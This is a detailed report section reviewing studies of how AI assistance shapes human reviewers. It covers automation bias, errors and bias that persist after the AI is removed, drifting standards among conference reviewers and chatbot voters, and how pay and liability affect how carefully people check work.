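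Researchers could use realistic errors from court orders to test how people review drafts. *Jordan* alone contains a nonexistent case, a quotation that does not appear in the real case cited for it, and several reversed holdings, and the correct answer is known for each. Researchers could plant errors like these in drafts, tell some reviewers that a model wrote the draft and others that a junior lawyer did, and record which sources each reviewer opened. If reviewers opened fewer sources when they believed a model had written the draft, that would be evidence of automation bias.

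## What reviewers carry over when the machine is taken away

A doctor who accepts a wrong sentence in a machine's draft may be deferring to the machine, or may have come to think such sentences are acceptable. The signed document looks the same either way. The difference appears when the doctor works without a draft, because only a changed judgement persists once the machine's advice is gone. Carry-over is an effect of machine assistance that remains after the assistance ends.

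Several laboratory experiments have found carry-over, some of it large. But most used simple images and tested people within minutes, so they are weak evidence about how much a doctor or lawyer carries over from months of reviewing drafts.

### How to test for carry-over

To test what people carry over, researchers have one group work with a machine whose errors follow a known pattern, while another group does the same task alone. They then give both groups the same new cases without the machine. If the first group makes the machine's characteristic errors more often than the second, it has carried over some of the machine's error pattern.

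The group that works alone is essential because comparing people's assisted work with their own later unaided work would partly measure how useful the machine was. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, point out that people who do worse without a useful tool have not necessarily become less competent by using it. People in both groups also tire, practise and forget during a study, so comparing the groups helps separate these effects from the machine's.

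A rise in only the errors the machine used to make suggests that reviewers learned them from it, whereas a general rise in errors could come from fatigue or lack of practice.

### Errors that outlast the advice

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from images of tissue. Half the participants learned that a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and the other half learned the reverse. A simulated AI labelled every sample correctly except those with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells, which it always mislabelled.

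These errors were fairly easy to see. In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those without the AI misclassified an average of 0.69 of the ten critical samples, and those with it misclassified 2.21. The AI stayed on throughout, so the experiment shows automation bias but doesn't measure carry-over.

In the second experiment, 199 people recruited online classified 60 samples and then 25 more. About half of the participants had the AI's advice for the first 60, and nobody had it for the last 25. The assisted group got 35% of the critical samples wrong while they had the advice, compared with 6% for the other group. Without it, they got 18% wrong, compared with 5%, so the difference between the groups fell by a little over half.

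In the third experiment, 197 participants each classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it, some starting with the AI and others without. Those who started with the AI got 37% of the critical samples wrong while using it and 33% wrong after it was removed. Those who started alone got 7% wrong, but despite this practice, their error rate also rose to 37% when they used the AI.

Later experiments found the same effect. Vicente and colleagues repeated the test with 86 medical students in 2025. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* includes a version of the test with a group that never had the AI. The table shows the share of critical samples that people got wrong when working alone.

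| Participants | People compared | Wrong after using the AI | Wrong without having used it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online, 2023, second experiment | 199 | 18% | 5% |
| Online, 2023, third experiment | 197 | 33% | 7% |
| Medical students, 2025 | 86 | 26% | 1% |
| Online, 2026, no warning about AI errors | 162 | 24% | 6% |

People differed widely around the averages. If everyone in the third experiment had had the same 33% chance of misclassifying each of the ten critical samples, the standard deviation of their individual error rates would have been about 15 percentage points, but it was 38. Some participants apparently adopted the AI's rule almost completely, and others hardly at all.

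Noticing that the AI made mistakes was not enough to prevent carry-over. About 81% of participants in the third experiment said they had noticed some. In the 2026 experiment, participants who had received no warning estimated the AI's error rate at 19.3% on average, close to the true 16.7%, but still repeated its errors.

### A slow adjustment or a new rule?

Vicente and Matute suggest that participants may have needed time to start looking carefully again after letting the AI do the work, or may have learned a new rule from its answers.

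The ambiguous samples help distinguish between these explanations. After switching the AI off, the researchers included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the instructions did not cover and the AI had never labelled. In the third experiment, people who had begun with the AI put 74% of these samples in the category its error favoured, compared with 53% for those who had not yet used it. Among the medical students, the figures were 76% and 39%. Carelessness might produce more errors, but it would not obviously make people lean the same way as the AI on these samples.

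The timing of the errors also favours a learned rule. In the third experiment, errors did not decline significantly between the first and second halves of the unaided phase. They should have declined if participants were slowly readjusting to working alone. That phase lasted only 40 samples, though, so a slower recovery could have gone unnoticed.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues suggest that a shifted threshold could explain the medical students' results. A student who moves the cutoff for a positive diagnosis from 50% dark cells to 35% will call the 40% samples positive, as the AI did, and the 50% samples too. The 60% samples become easier to classify because they are further from the cutoff.

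This could explain why the students seemed to carry over both the AI's errors and its correct guidance. On the other samples, those who had used the AI made almost no errors, while the other group got about 2% wrong. That two-point gain is small beside the 25-point loss on the critical samples, and the AI users may have learned a single new cutoff that caused both. The published significance tests probably overstate how certain the results are, because they treated every answer as independent even though each student gave many.

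A shifted cutoff resembles a change in a reviewer's acceptance threshold, the quality a text must reach before the reviewer accepts it. In both cases, the person reaches a different verdict on the same material. However, these participants had learned the original rule only minutes earlier and may reasonably have suspected that the AI's answers reflected information missing from the instructions. A doctor's idea of an acceptable note rests on years of practice and may be much harder to change.

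### Learning from a machine and from other people

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether a machine influences people more than a colleague would, in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants in total.

In the main experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these judgements, and it chose "more sad" 65% of the time. The model exaggerated a small human bias, apparently because the judgements it learned from were inconsistent.

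Another 50 people then did the task with this model. They gave their own answer to each group of faces, saw the model's answer and could then change theirs. Their share of "more sad" answers was 49.9% before they worked with the model. With the model it averaged 56.3%, and it reached 61.4% in the last block of trials. These figures count the answers people gave before seeing the model's answer to the same faces, so participants could not have been copying that answer.

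People who saw answers from other humans showed no significant shift, answering "more sad" 51.5% of the time, compared with 50.6% before. But the human partners were less biased than the model, so there was less bias to pick up. To separate the effect of the answers from the effect of their source, Glickman and Sharot told some participants that the model's answers came from humans, and told others that human answers came from an AI. Both groups shifted, answering "more sad" about 55% of the time in the last block. The model therefore had a stronger influence partly because its answers were more biased and partly because people knew they came from an AI.

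A machine can also improve people's unaided judgement. In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. After each estimate, they saw an algorithm's answer. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, while one that overestimated by about 25 points raised their estimates by about 2 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were about equally strong relative to people's normal variation. Junior doctors could learn good habits from good drafts in the same way.

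In both of these experiments, the machine kept answering after each judgement, so they show learning during use rather than carry-over after removal. A third experiment removed the machine. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, then looked at images of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Afterwards, they chose white men 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such increase. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long any of these effects last.

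### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Co-writing experiments are closer to document review than experiments with faces or dots, because they use text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant built on GPT-3, a much older model than today's, set up to favour one side. These writers argued for that side more often, and their answers to a later survey also moved towards it. Later experiments by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found similar shifts on other social issues, even when the researchers warned people that the assistant was biased.

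People may change their stated opinion to match what they have just written, whoever suggested the words. That could also happen to a lawyer who signs a model's argument. But the surveys came soon after the writing and asked about public questions such as social media, so they don't show whether the effect lasts or whether it makes a person more willing to accept an unsupported sentence in a brief.

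### Lost skill and changed standards

A reviewer can leave an error in a document because they have lost the skill to find it, or because their standard has changed and they let it pass when they see it. Practice might restore the skill, but correcting a changed standard requires agreement on what counts as an error.

Accuracy scores can fail to distinguish the two. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Cabitza and Vicente gave medical students different kinds of AI support and then tested them without it. Some students had learned after each case whether they and the AI were right. They later answered 56% of the cases that depended on a hidden diagnostic criterion correctly, compared with 48% for students who had received only the AI's advice.

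Students could have scored higher on those 30 cases just by saying "positive" more readily, because "positive" was the right answer to all of them, so the higher score doesn't establish a gain in skill. On the other 40 cases, the students who had received feedback did worse, at 74% compared with 78%, and overall accuracy was almost the same in both groups. A test of reviewers likewise needs sound documents as well as faulty ones, because a reviewer who becomes more suspicious will catch more errors but also object to more correct sentences.

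Evidence of lost skill among practising doctors comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after doctors began using it routinely. According to Sánchez, the share of these examinations in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The main objection is that the study had no comparison group of doctors who did not use AI over the same period. The patients examined before and after were different people, and workloads or staffing may have changed. If doctors tended to use AI for certain kinds of patients, the patients they examined without it may also have had fewer adenomas. Detection rates vary widely between settings: doctors without AI found adenomas in 40.4% of patients in one randomized trial that Sánchez describes and 20.3% in another. A six-point fall could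 therefore come from a modest change in who was examined, and Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further testing.

Even if AI use caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost a skill. They may still have been able to find the growths but searched less thoroughly because they were used to software pointing them out. They may also have become less inclined to remove very small growths. A laboratory can confirm an adenoma only after the doctor takes a sample, so this change of standard would also lower the detection rate.

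In the same two randomized trials, AI assistance raised doctors' detection rates from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other. A hospital that always has the software available could still benefit overall, even if its doctors do worse without it.

Trainees have a different problem, because they may never acquire the skill. Bastani and colleagues gave some high-school classes unrestricted access to a GPT-based assistant while they practised mathematics. These students did better in practice but scored about 5 percentage points lower than a control group on an exam taken without the assistant. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the exam results with methods suited to the small number of classrooms and found a 95% confidence interval from 12 points lower to 1.5 points higher. The harm is uncertain, but the gain in practice clearly did not produce a similar gain on the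 exam, so a law firm should be cautious about judging a junior lawyer's ability from assisted work alone.

### Looking for transmitted bias in forecasts

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for transmitted bias outside the laboratory, using 179 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. The questions were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Spiro tested whether the crowd's forecasts moved towards those of three language models by more than the actual outcomes would explain.

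The crowd moved about 2.3% of the way towards the models' forecasts (95% confidence interval −2.7% to 7.3%), which was not statistically significant. If the models' average forecast was 20 points above the crowd's, that would be a move of about half a point, or about 1.5 points at the top of the interval. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as its own estimate, so it cannot rule out a slight influence, but it is evidence against a large one in this group over this period.

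The study's timing is a serious limitation. Spiro used the first crowd forecast recorded after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT had been available for about two months. The model forecasts came from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which forecasters could not have consulted then. Nobody recorded which forecasters used ChatGPT, and the crowd forecast was a kind of median, which a few influenced people would barely move. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than the models and had little reason to defer to them. The result is therefore very weak evidence about a doctor who has edited a model's drafts every day for two years.

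The paper reports that even before ChatGPT, the crowd tended to overestimate in the same subject areas as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five areas. Five is too few for much confidence, but language models are trained on human writing, so we should expect some shared errors. A lawyer whose unaided briefs read like a model's may therefore have written that way before using one.

### From tissue samples to documents

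Reviewers should be more likely to carry over a model's regular tendencies than its isolated mistakes. The AI in the tissue experiments made the same error every time, so people could learn it as a rule, which they could not do with an invented case in a legal brief. The drafted replies to patients in the studies described earlier also had regular tendencies. They rarely asked about symptoms, often proposed treatment and tended to leave out instructions to come in. A doctor who has approved hundreds of these replies might start to write in the same way. This is an inference, because the studies that compared drafts with doctors' own replies did not retest the doctors after they had used the drafts for a long time.

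The closest report from working clinicians is a case study by Kwong and colleagues, described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. A group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria. If so, professional experience does not prevent this kind of learning, although a case study cannot rule out other causes.

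Professionals also get corrections that the laboratory participants lacked. A patient may return with worse symptoms, or an opposing lawyer may expose a misquoted case. This feedback could undo some carry-over, but it is slow and inconsistent. A doctor may never learn that a missing question delayed a diagnosis, and nobody is likely to complain that notes have become slightly vaguer.

It is also unclear how long carry-over lasts. The 2026 tissue experiment took about 13 minutes, including the unaided phase. Corbett and Tangen ran a much longer study, which Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed. They had an AI talk people out of false beliefs about psychology, and the benefit over a neutral conversation was still present two months later. That AI was trying to persuade people with sound arguments, whereas a scribe's draft influences a doctor only incidentally, if at all. The study still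 shows that a brief exchange with a machine can change people's beliefs for months.

A hospital introducing drafted replies could test for carry-over by giving the drafts to a randomly chosen half of its doctors and, several months later, asking all of them to answer the same invented messages unaided. It would count how often each group left out questions and instructions that the drafts usually omit. The doctors would also review a set of finished replies, only some of them faulty, marking every fault they noticed and saying which ones they would correct. Doctors who had used the drafts would have lost skill or attention if they noticed fewer faults than the other group, and would have lowered their standard if they noticed as many but chose to correct fewer.

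## Whether reviewers' standards change over the years

Carry-over experiments track a machine's influence on people for minutes, or occasionally months. Doctors and lawyers may review machine drafts for the rest of their careers, which leaves far more time for their standards to drift. Their judgments could come to match the machine's, but they could also tire of recurring patterns in its drafts, or expect more of it as it improves.

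The most informative studies of drift cover scientists who review conference papers and members of the public who compare chatbots. Both groups' standards seem to have changed, but not simply by moving closer to the machine's.

### What could change

Suppose a doctor reads 100 visit notes in 2024 and would sign 70 of them, then reads the same notes in 2028 without remembering them.

If her acceptance threshold has fallen, she might sign 80 notes in 2028, made up of the original 70 and the 10 that came closest to passing before. She would still rank the notes in the same order. If her threshold moves towards the machine's standard, it settles at the quality of the drafts she sees every day, so it falls if those drafts are worse than what she used to demand and rises if they are better.

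She might instead sign 70 notes both times, but not the same ones. Perhaps she used to care most about whether a note explained the choice of treatment, and now cares more about whether it is complete and neatly arranged. Researchers could test whether she has moved towards the machine's preferences by having a model score the same notes, then checking whether each feature's influence on her verdicts is now closer to its influence on the model's scores.

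A doctor who reviews a scribe's notes might also start to write like the scribe. This would show in what she says and writes without help. It need not affect which notes she signs, because she could pick up phrases the scribe uses often and still notice a wrong dose.

### Why a trend in scores is not enough

A trend in scores, like a trend in clinicians' editing, may come from changes in the texts rather than in the reviewers. Standards can also change while scores stay level. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of comparisons in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, calculate that an average model from the end of that period would be expected to score about 78% against one from the start, so voters were rejecting answers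 about as often as before even though the answers were much better.

A fixed comparator solves this problem. Researchers can ask people to judge texts that have not changed, so any difference in verdict must come from the people or the conditions in which they judge. Or researchers can keep the changing texts and add a rater whose standard is known to be constant, such as a saved model that nobody updates or gives new instructions. The model can even be a poor judge, as long as it judges every year's texts in the same way.

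### Conference reviewers and elaborate vocabulary

Zheng's *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026) used 124,615 published human reviews of 32,638 papers submitted from 2018 to 2025 to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and 81,850 machine reviews of papers from the same years. According to Zheng, one family of models produced all the machine reviews between February and April 2025 from a single prompt, so this "frozen rater" applied one standard to all eight years.

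Zheng measured how elaborate each abstract's vocabulary was by counting the syllables in its long words, excluding technical terms, relative to the abstract's length. For each year, a regression estimated how many standard deviations a paper's score rose when its vocabulary was one standard deviation more elaborate. The regression held technical jargon, variation in sentence length and abstract length constant.

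| Year | Human reviewers | Frozen rater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | +0.142 | +0.080 |
| 2019 | +0.081 | +0.077 |
| 2020 | +0.018 | +0.101 |
| 2021 | +0.060 | +0.060 |
| 2022 | +0.080 | +0.113 |
| 2023 | +0.015 | +0.071 |
| 2024 | +0.024 | +0.063 |
| 2025 | −0.015 | +0.082 |

A change in the papers should affect both columns, while a change in human standards affects only the first. The estimate of drift is therefore:

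change in human preference = human trend − frozen rater's trend

Between 2018 and 2025, the human coefficient fell by 0.157 and the frozen rater's rose by 0.002, a difference of 0.159. Comparing only those two years exaggerates the drift, because the human coefficient was highest in 2018, the year with the fewest papers. Using all eight years, Zheng estimates that the human coefficient fell by 0.010 a year relative to the frozen rater's (90% interval 0.004 to 0.016), or about 0.07 over the whole period.

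In 2018, human reviewers rewarded elaborate vocabulary more than the frozen rater did. Their coefficient later fell to about zero, whereas it should have settled near +0.08 if they had been adopting the machine's standard. They still cared about writing, since they kept giving higher scores to abstracts with varied sentence lengths, which barely affected the frozen rater's scores. When Zheng repeated the analysis with 40 lists of random words, none produced as large a decline.

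One explanation is that elaborate prose used to take effort, so readers could infer something about the author from it, but now anyone can get it from a chatbot. Zheng notes that a change of taste would look the same. The evidence from timing is mixed. The decline was statistically significant from 2022 to 2025 but not from 2018 to 2021, which fits the chatbot explanation. However, the human coefficient had already dropped to +0.018 in 2020, two years before ChatGPT.

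A more basic objection is that the method works only if a change in the papers affects both raters similarly, and it might not. Suppose elaborate words now come mainly from weaker authors, because they rely more on chatbots. Reviewers who look only at the science would give those papers low scores, and the human coefficient would fall even though no reviewer had changed their mind about vocabulary. The coefficient for a machine that cannot distinguish weak papers from strong ones would not fall for this reason.

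Both parts of this explanation have some support. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, found that the most common rating for ICLR papers with substantial model-written text was 3, compared with 6 for other papers. When they had GPT-4o review papers by itself, it gave nearly all of them a 6 or a 7. However, only 3.3% of the 2025 papers contained that much model-written text, which seems too few to account for the whole decline. The random word lists make a general weakening of the human coefficients unlikely, but they do not rule out this cause.

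Sharma and colleagues detected substantial model-written text in 26.65% of the supposedly human reviews from 2025. If those reviews favoured elaborate words as the frozen rater did, unaided reviewers must have turned against such words more than the table suggests. But if model-assisted reviews gave everything a middling score, they would have pushed the coefficient towards zero even if unaided reviewers' standards had not changed.

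Zheng could not follow individual reviewers, so new people with different tastes may have joined while the old ones stayed the same. The number of submissions in the data grew from 935 to 11,667. Zheng also measured vocabulary in the abstracts, mostly as first submitted, while the machine read full papers, including later revisions. The study also provides no evidence about acceptance thresholds, because Zheng put each year's scores on a common scale, which removes any general change in leniency.

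### Chatbot users who became harder to please

The Arena study does measure something close to an acceptance threshold. A visitor types a request, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad". Chen and colleagues describe the vote with a simple model. Let *q*A and *q*B be the quality of the two answers as the voter sees it, and *r* the voter's acceptance threshold. Then:

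the vote is "both are bad" when max(*q*A, *q*B) < *r*

A voter rejects both answers if neither meets their threshold, and otherwise picks the better one. If the answers are worth 5 and 6 and the threshold is 5.5, the voter picks the second. If the threshold rises to 6.5, the voter rejects both, though the second is still better. A rising threshold should therefore produce more rejections without changing which model people prefer.

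Chen and colleagues tested this on 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that their developers had published as fixed versions. On average, 17.1% of votes were "both are bad", and within the same pair this share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that received at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

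The rise might have come from a new crowd of fussier voters, or from people asking harder questions. Neither explains much of it:

| Votes compared, always within the same pair of models | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
| --- | --- |
| All votes | 1.71 |
| Votes by the same person | 1.90 |
| Votes by the same person on that same pair | 2.30 |
| First votes of newcomers, by month of arrival | 1.25 |
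| Easy, single-question requests in English | 1.30 |

Here, "the same person" means the same network address, which several people may share. The newcomers had no earlier recorded vote on the site, so if they became more demanding, it was probably through using chatbots elsewhere.

The ranking barely changed in 2024. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model won about two thirds of the time, with a trend of 0.00 points a month, while rejections rose by 1.91 points a month. The stronger model's share had fallen by as much as 9.4 points during 2023, when there were few votes, before levelling off late in the year. A stable average can also result from changes that cancel out, for instance if voters came to prefer shorter answers from some models and longer ones from others.

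Chen and colleagues could not distinguish a higher threshold from closer scrutiny. A voter who learns to spot invented facts will reject more answers without demanding anything new, because *q* has fallen and not *r*. In a hospital, doctors who scrutinise more closely catch more errors, whereas doctors with a higher threshold may only rewrite more sentences they dislike. Researchers would need answers with known faults to separate the two effects, but the Arena records contain no text.

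Either way, voters did not settle for what the older models gave them, but machines may still have influenced their standards by raising them. The most likely explanation is that, as better models kept arriving, people came to expect every model to do what the best ones could. A doctor might similarly grow impatient with a colleague's sparse handwritten note after a year of full, well-organised drafts. But the Arena data do not include which other models each voter had used, and the models' average quality rose so steadily that its effect cannot be separated from that of anything else that grew over the same months.

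Both studies are preprints, and neither involves people who are liable for the documents they sign. An Arena voter can reject two answers with one click and leave, but a doctor who rejects a draft has to write the note, and so may keep signing drafts even after coming to think less of them.

### Picking up the machine's words

The clearest sign that people are becoming more like chatbots is their vocabulary. In the first years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots overused certain words, most famously "delve", and these words soon became more common in scientific abstracts and peer reviews. Written text can't show that people had adopted the words, because a chatbot may have supplied them, so researchers have turned to unscripted speech.

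Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, transcribed podcasts and used software to keep only spontaneous conversation, which left 824,634 episodes. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they combined data on other words whose use had followed the same trend before its release. Thirteen to eighteen months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above that estimate (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%).

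Other words besides "delve" were also affected. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in these podcasts and 8 became less common. The change was clear for 13 of the words that rose and 2 of those that fell.

In a smaller study with similar results, *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) compared 22 million words of science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022. Of 20 words associated with chatbots, 14 became more common, while the 87 synonyms used for comparison split almost evenly between rises and falls. Some of the 20 became less common, significantly so for "crucial" and "realm". They leave open whether chatbots caused the shift.

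An experiment by Yakura and colleagues shows how people might pick up such words. The 496 participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

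The later use of "delve" suggests that such habits can reverse. Its use in podcasts peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15% below the expected level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in a general sample. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI, and newer models also used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed more common.

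Reviewers can adopt a machine's vocabulary without adopting its judgement. ICLR reviewers gave less credit for elaborate vocabulary in roughly the same years that podcast speakers adopted some of it. Vocabulary could still affect how reviewers edit. For example, a doctor who has started to say "likely" as often as the AI scribe writes it may stop deleting it from drafts of visit notes. Nobody has shown this, and it is hard to see how vocabulary would affect the review of most errors that matter, such as a wrong drug or an invented case.

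### Reviews that models wrote

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,000 reviews of 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Each paper had one review that detection software classified as human and one that it classified as model-written. The human reviews were 32% more likely to name clarity as a strength, 58% more likely to name it as a weakness, and 32% more likely to comment on the research's relevance. The model-written reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility, and their average score was slightly higher, at 4.43 against 4.13. Because the study compares human reviews with model-written ones, it does not show that human reviewers have adopted the machine's criteria.

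Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models have begun to change the criteria researchers use. That conclusion is fair for the conference as a whole, since about a fifth of its reviews came from models. About 17% of human reviews named clarity as a strength. If model-written reviews name it roughly a third less often, replacing a fifth of the human reviews lowers the overall figure to about 16%.

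But this change could have happened without anyone thinking differently about clarity. Both sets of reviews date from the same year, so the comparison shows how models differ from people, not how people have changed. The reviews that people wrote themselves still gave clarity its usual attention. Someone who submits a model's review has delegated the judgement, and may still hold the same standards without having applied them. To show that a person's standards had changed, researchers would need that person's own opinion of a paper, formed without a model, before and after a period of using one.

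Reviewers who used a model probably didn't all delegate the whole judgement to it, either. Sharma and colleagues found that reviews GPT-4o wrote by itself for ordinary ICLR 2025 papers gave scores 1.62 points higher than human reviews did. Reviews people submitted with detectable help from a model gave scores only 0.24 points higher than human reviews of the same papers in 2024 and 2025. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that many of these reviewers chose the score themselves and used the model for the prose.

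Delegation and drift need different remedies. A conference, hospital or court can end delegation by getting reviewers to go back to reading the documents themselves. But if the reviewers' standards have drifted, they will read the documents and still let the same faults through.

### A test for doctors and lawyers

None of the clinical and legal studies described earlier had people judge the same documents years apart, so it is unknown whether doctors' and lawyers' standards are drifting, or in which direction.

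The most direct test would have reviewers judge documents from a fixed bank over several years. Researchers would collect several hundred visit notes or briefs, some sound and some with known faults, and keep the recordings or cited cases needed to check them. Every six months, each reviewer would judge a new random selection without knowing whether a person or a model had written each document. No reviewer would see the same document twice.

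As in the hospital test for carry-over, reviewers would mark every fault they noticed and say whether they would still sign, which would distinguish a change in their threshold for signing from a failure to notice errors. They would also choose the better of two documents, and a change in those choices would show that they had begun to reward different features. Researchers could have a saved model score the same bank and check whether the reviewers' preferences were getting closer to the model's. To track changes in their own wording, reviewers could dictate a short note or argument.

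Standards in medicine and law also change for good reasons. A new guideline can make last year's treatment plan wrong, and a court can overrule a case that a brief cites. The planted faults should therefore be ones that stay wrong, such as a drug the patient never mentioned or a quotation that does not appear in the cited case. The test also needs reviewers who do not yet use drafting software, because changing professional fashions can shift reviewers' standards too. A hospital could do this by giving an AI scribe to randomly chosen departments first and to the others a year or two later, although the comparison would end once every department had it.

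To detect a rise from 70% to 75% in the share of documents that reviewers sign, researchers would need about 1,250 judgements at each date, which is a manageable 21 documents from each of 60 reviewers. In practice they would need more, because one reviewer's verdicts tend to resemble each other, and more still to compare departments.

Existing records might give a quicker, rougher answer. Zheng lists clinical scoring among the settings where a frozen rater could work. If senior doctors at a hospital have scored trainees' notes for years, researchers could have one saved model score the same notes and compare the trend in its scores with the trend in the doctors', as in the ICLR study. They would have to run a copy of the model themselves, because a supplier can change a hosted model without telling anyone.

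## How pay and liability affect the effort put into checking

A reviewer who could find an error, and would refuse to sign if they found it, may still not look for it. Checking takes time, and it produces no visible result when the draft is sound. How carefully reviewers check therefore depends partly on how they are paid and on what happens to them when an error gets through.

Raters judge or label texts, often to help train language models. Many earn a fixed sum per item on crowd-work platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Doctors and lawyers more often earn a salary or fees, and are legally responsible for what they sign. Most of the pay experiments described here used crowd workers, and most of the accountability experiments used students or pilots, so much of what follows about doctors and lawyers is inference.

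### When careful checking pays

Someone who cared only about their own income would check carefully when:

chance that care prevents a loss × size of the loss > value of the extra time

Suppose careful reading takes a rater two extra minutes per item, worth $0.50 at $15 an hour. One item in ten is a test item, which has a known answer. A rater who skims fails half of the test items, and one who reads carefully passes them all. Care therefore prevents a failure on one item in twenty, and it pays only if a failure costs the rater more than $10:

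1/10 × 1/2 × $10 = $0.50

If an employer only withholds $1 for a failed item, the rater is better off skimming. Checking carefully is worthwhile for the rater only if a failure means losing future work.

Now suppose a salaried reviewer can spend ten extra minutes on a draft, worth $20. An error appears in 2% of drafts, and the extra time raises the detection rate from 50% to 90%. There is a 5% chance that someone traces a missed error to the reviewer, who then loses $10,000. The expected saving from care is:

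0.02 × 0.40 × 0.05 × $10,000 = $4

The reviewer would spend $20 of time to save $4. Care breaks even only when the chance of tracing reaches 25%.

The check could still be well worth making for everyone else. If each missed error costs somebody $10,000, whether or not anyone traces it, ten minutes of checking prevents $80 of harm on average. The reviewer gets $4 of that benefit, and the patient or client gets most of the rest.

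Both examples use invented numbers and leave out conscience, which can matter more than the threat of a penalty. If the salaried reviewer would give up $2,000 to avoid missing an error, that adds $16 to the value of checking, enough to break even. Many doctors probably care at least that much about a dangerous error, though perhaps not about a misplaced sentence in a patient's history.

Better drafts weaken the salaried reviewer's incentive, but the rater's stays the same, because the employer decides how many test items to include.

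### Test items, ratings and pay for agreement

Crowd-work platforms record the share of each worker's tasks that employers have approved, and employers use this figure to choose workers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, a study of AI use in online surveys, Xu and Malkin (2026) admitted only people with approval rates above 98% and, on Mechanical Turk, at least 100 approved tasks. A worker with 100 approvals would fall below the 98% cutoff after three rejections, which could easily cost more than $10 in future work. A worker with 10,000 approvals could have about 200 rejections before falling below it, so one careless answer is less of a risk for an experienced worker.

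Raters often fail test items. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study with 400 raters, mostly in Africa, who earned about $15 an hour. The researchers excluded 158 of them, or nearly 40%, for getting at least one of two "gotcha" items wrong, and another 18 for answering five or more items too quickly. Some of the 158 may have struggled with English rather than rushed, since the study included items to check language proficiency.

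Excluding raters after they fail test items protects the data but does not make anyone read more carefully. Raters will do that only if they expect the tests and lose something by failing them. Even then, the tests encourage care only about the kinds of error they contain. A rater who has learned that they contain obvious mistakes can look for those and skim the rest.

When a task has no known answer, such as choosing the better of two replies, an employer can pay raters according to how well their answers match other raters' answers. This is called peer prediction. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) explains how language models undermine it. If raters cannot coordinate, careful reading is the best way to reach the same answers. But if they can all ask a language model, they can agree more often by copying it.

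Their remedy groups questions by the answer a language model gives and compares raters' answers only within a group. A rater gains a point for agreeing with a colleague on the same question and loses one when their answers to two different questions match. Suppose a model calls ten comments toxic, while two careful raters both judge six toxic and four harmless. The raters agree on every comment, but their answers to different comments match only about half the time, so they gain points on average. Two raters who copied the model would answer "toxic" every time, so their answers would match just as often across different comments and they would gain nothing.

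The method did well in simulations with raters who copied a model or guessed on some items. It is less reliable with raters who read the text before deciding whether to follow the model. Zhang and colleagues think catching such raters may require many checks against known answers. Reviewers of machine drafts are in a similar position, because they see both the model's answer and the material they are supposed to judge.

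Agreement among reviewers who see the same suggestions can also make their work look better than it is. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowd workers labelled material for subjective tasks, some with suggestions from a language model. Those who saw suggestions often adopted them, which brought the overall mix of labels closer to the model's. Paying these workers for agreeing with each other would have partly rewarded them for following the model.

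### Raters who use language models

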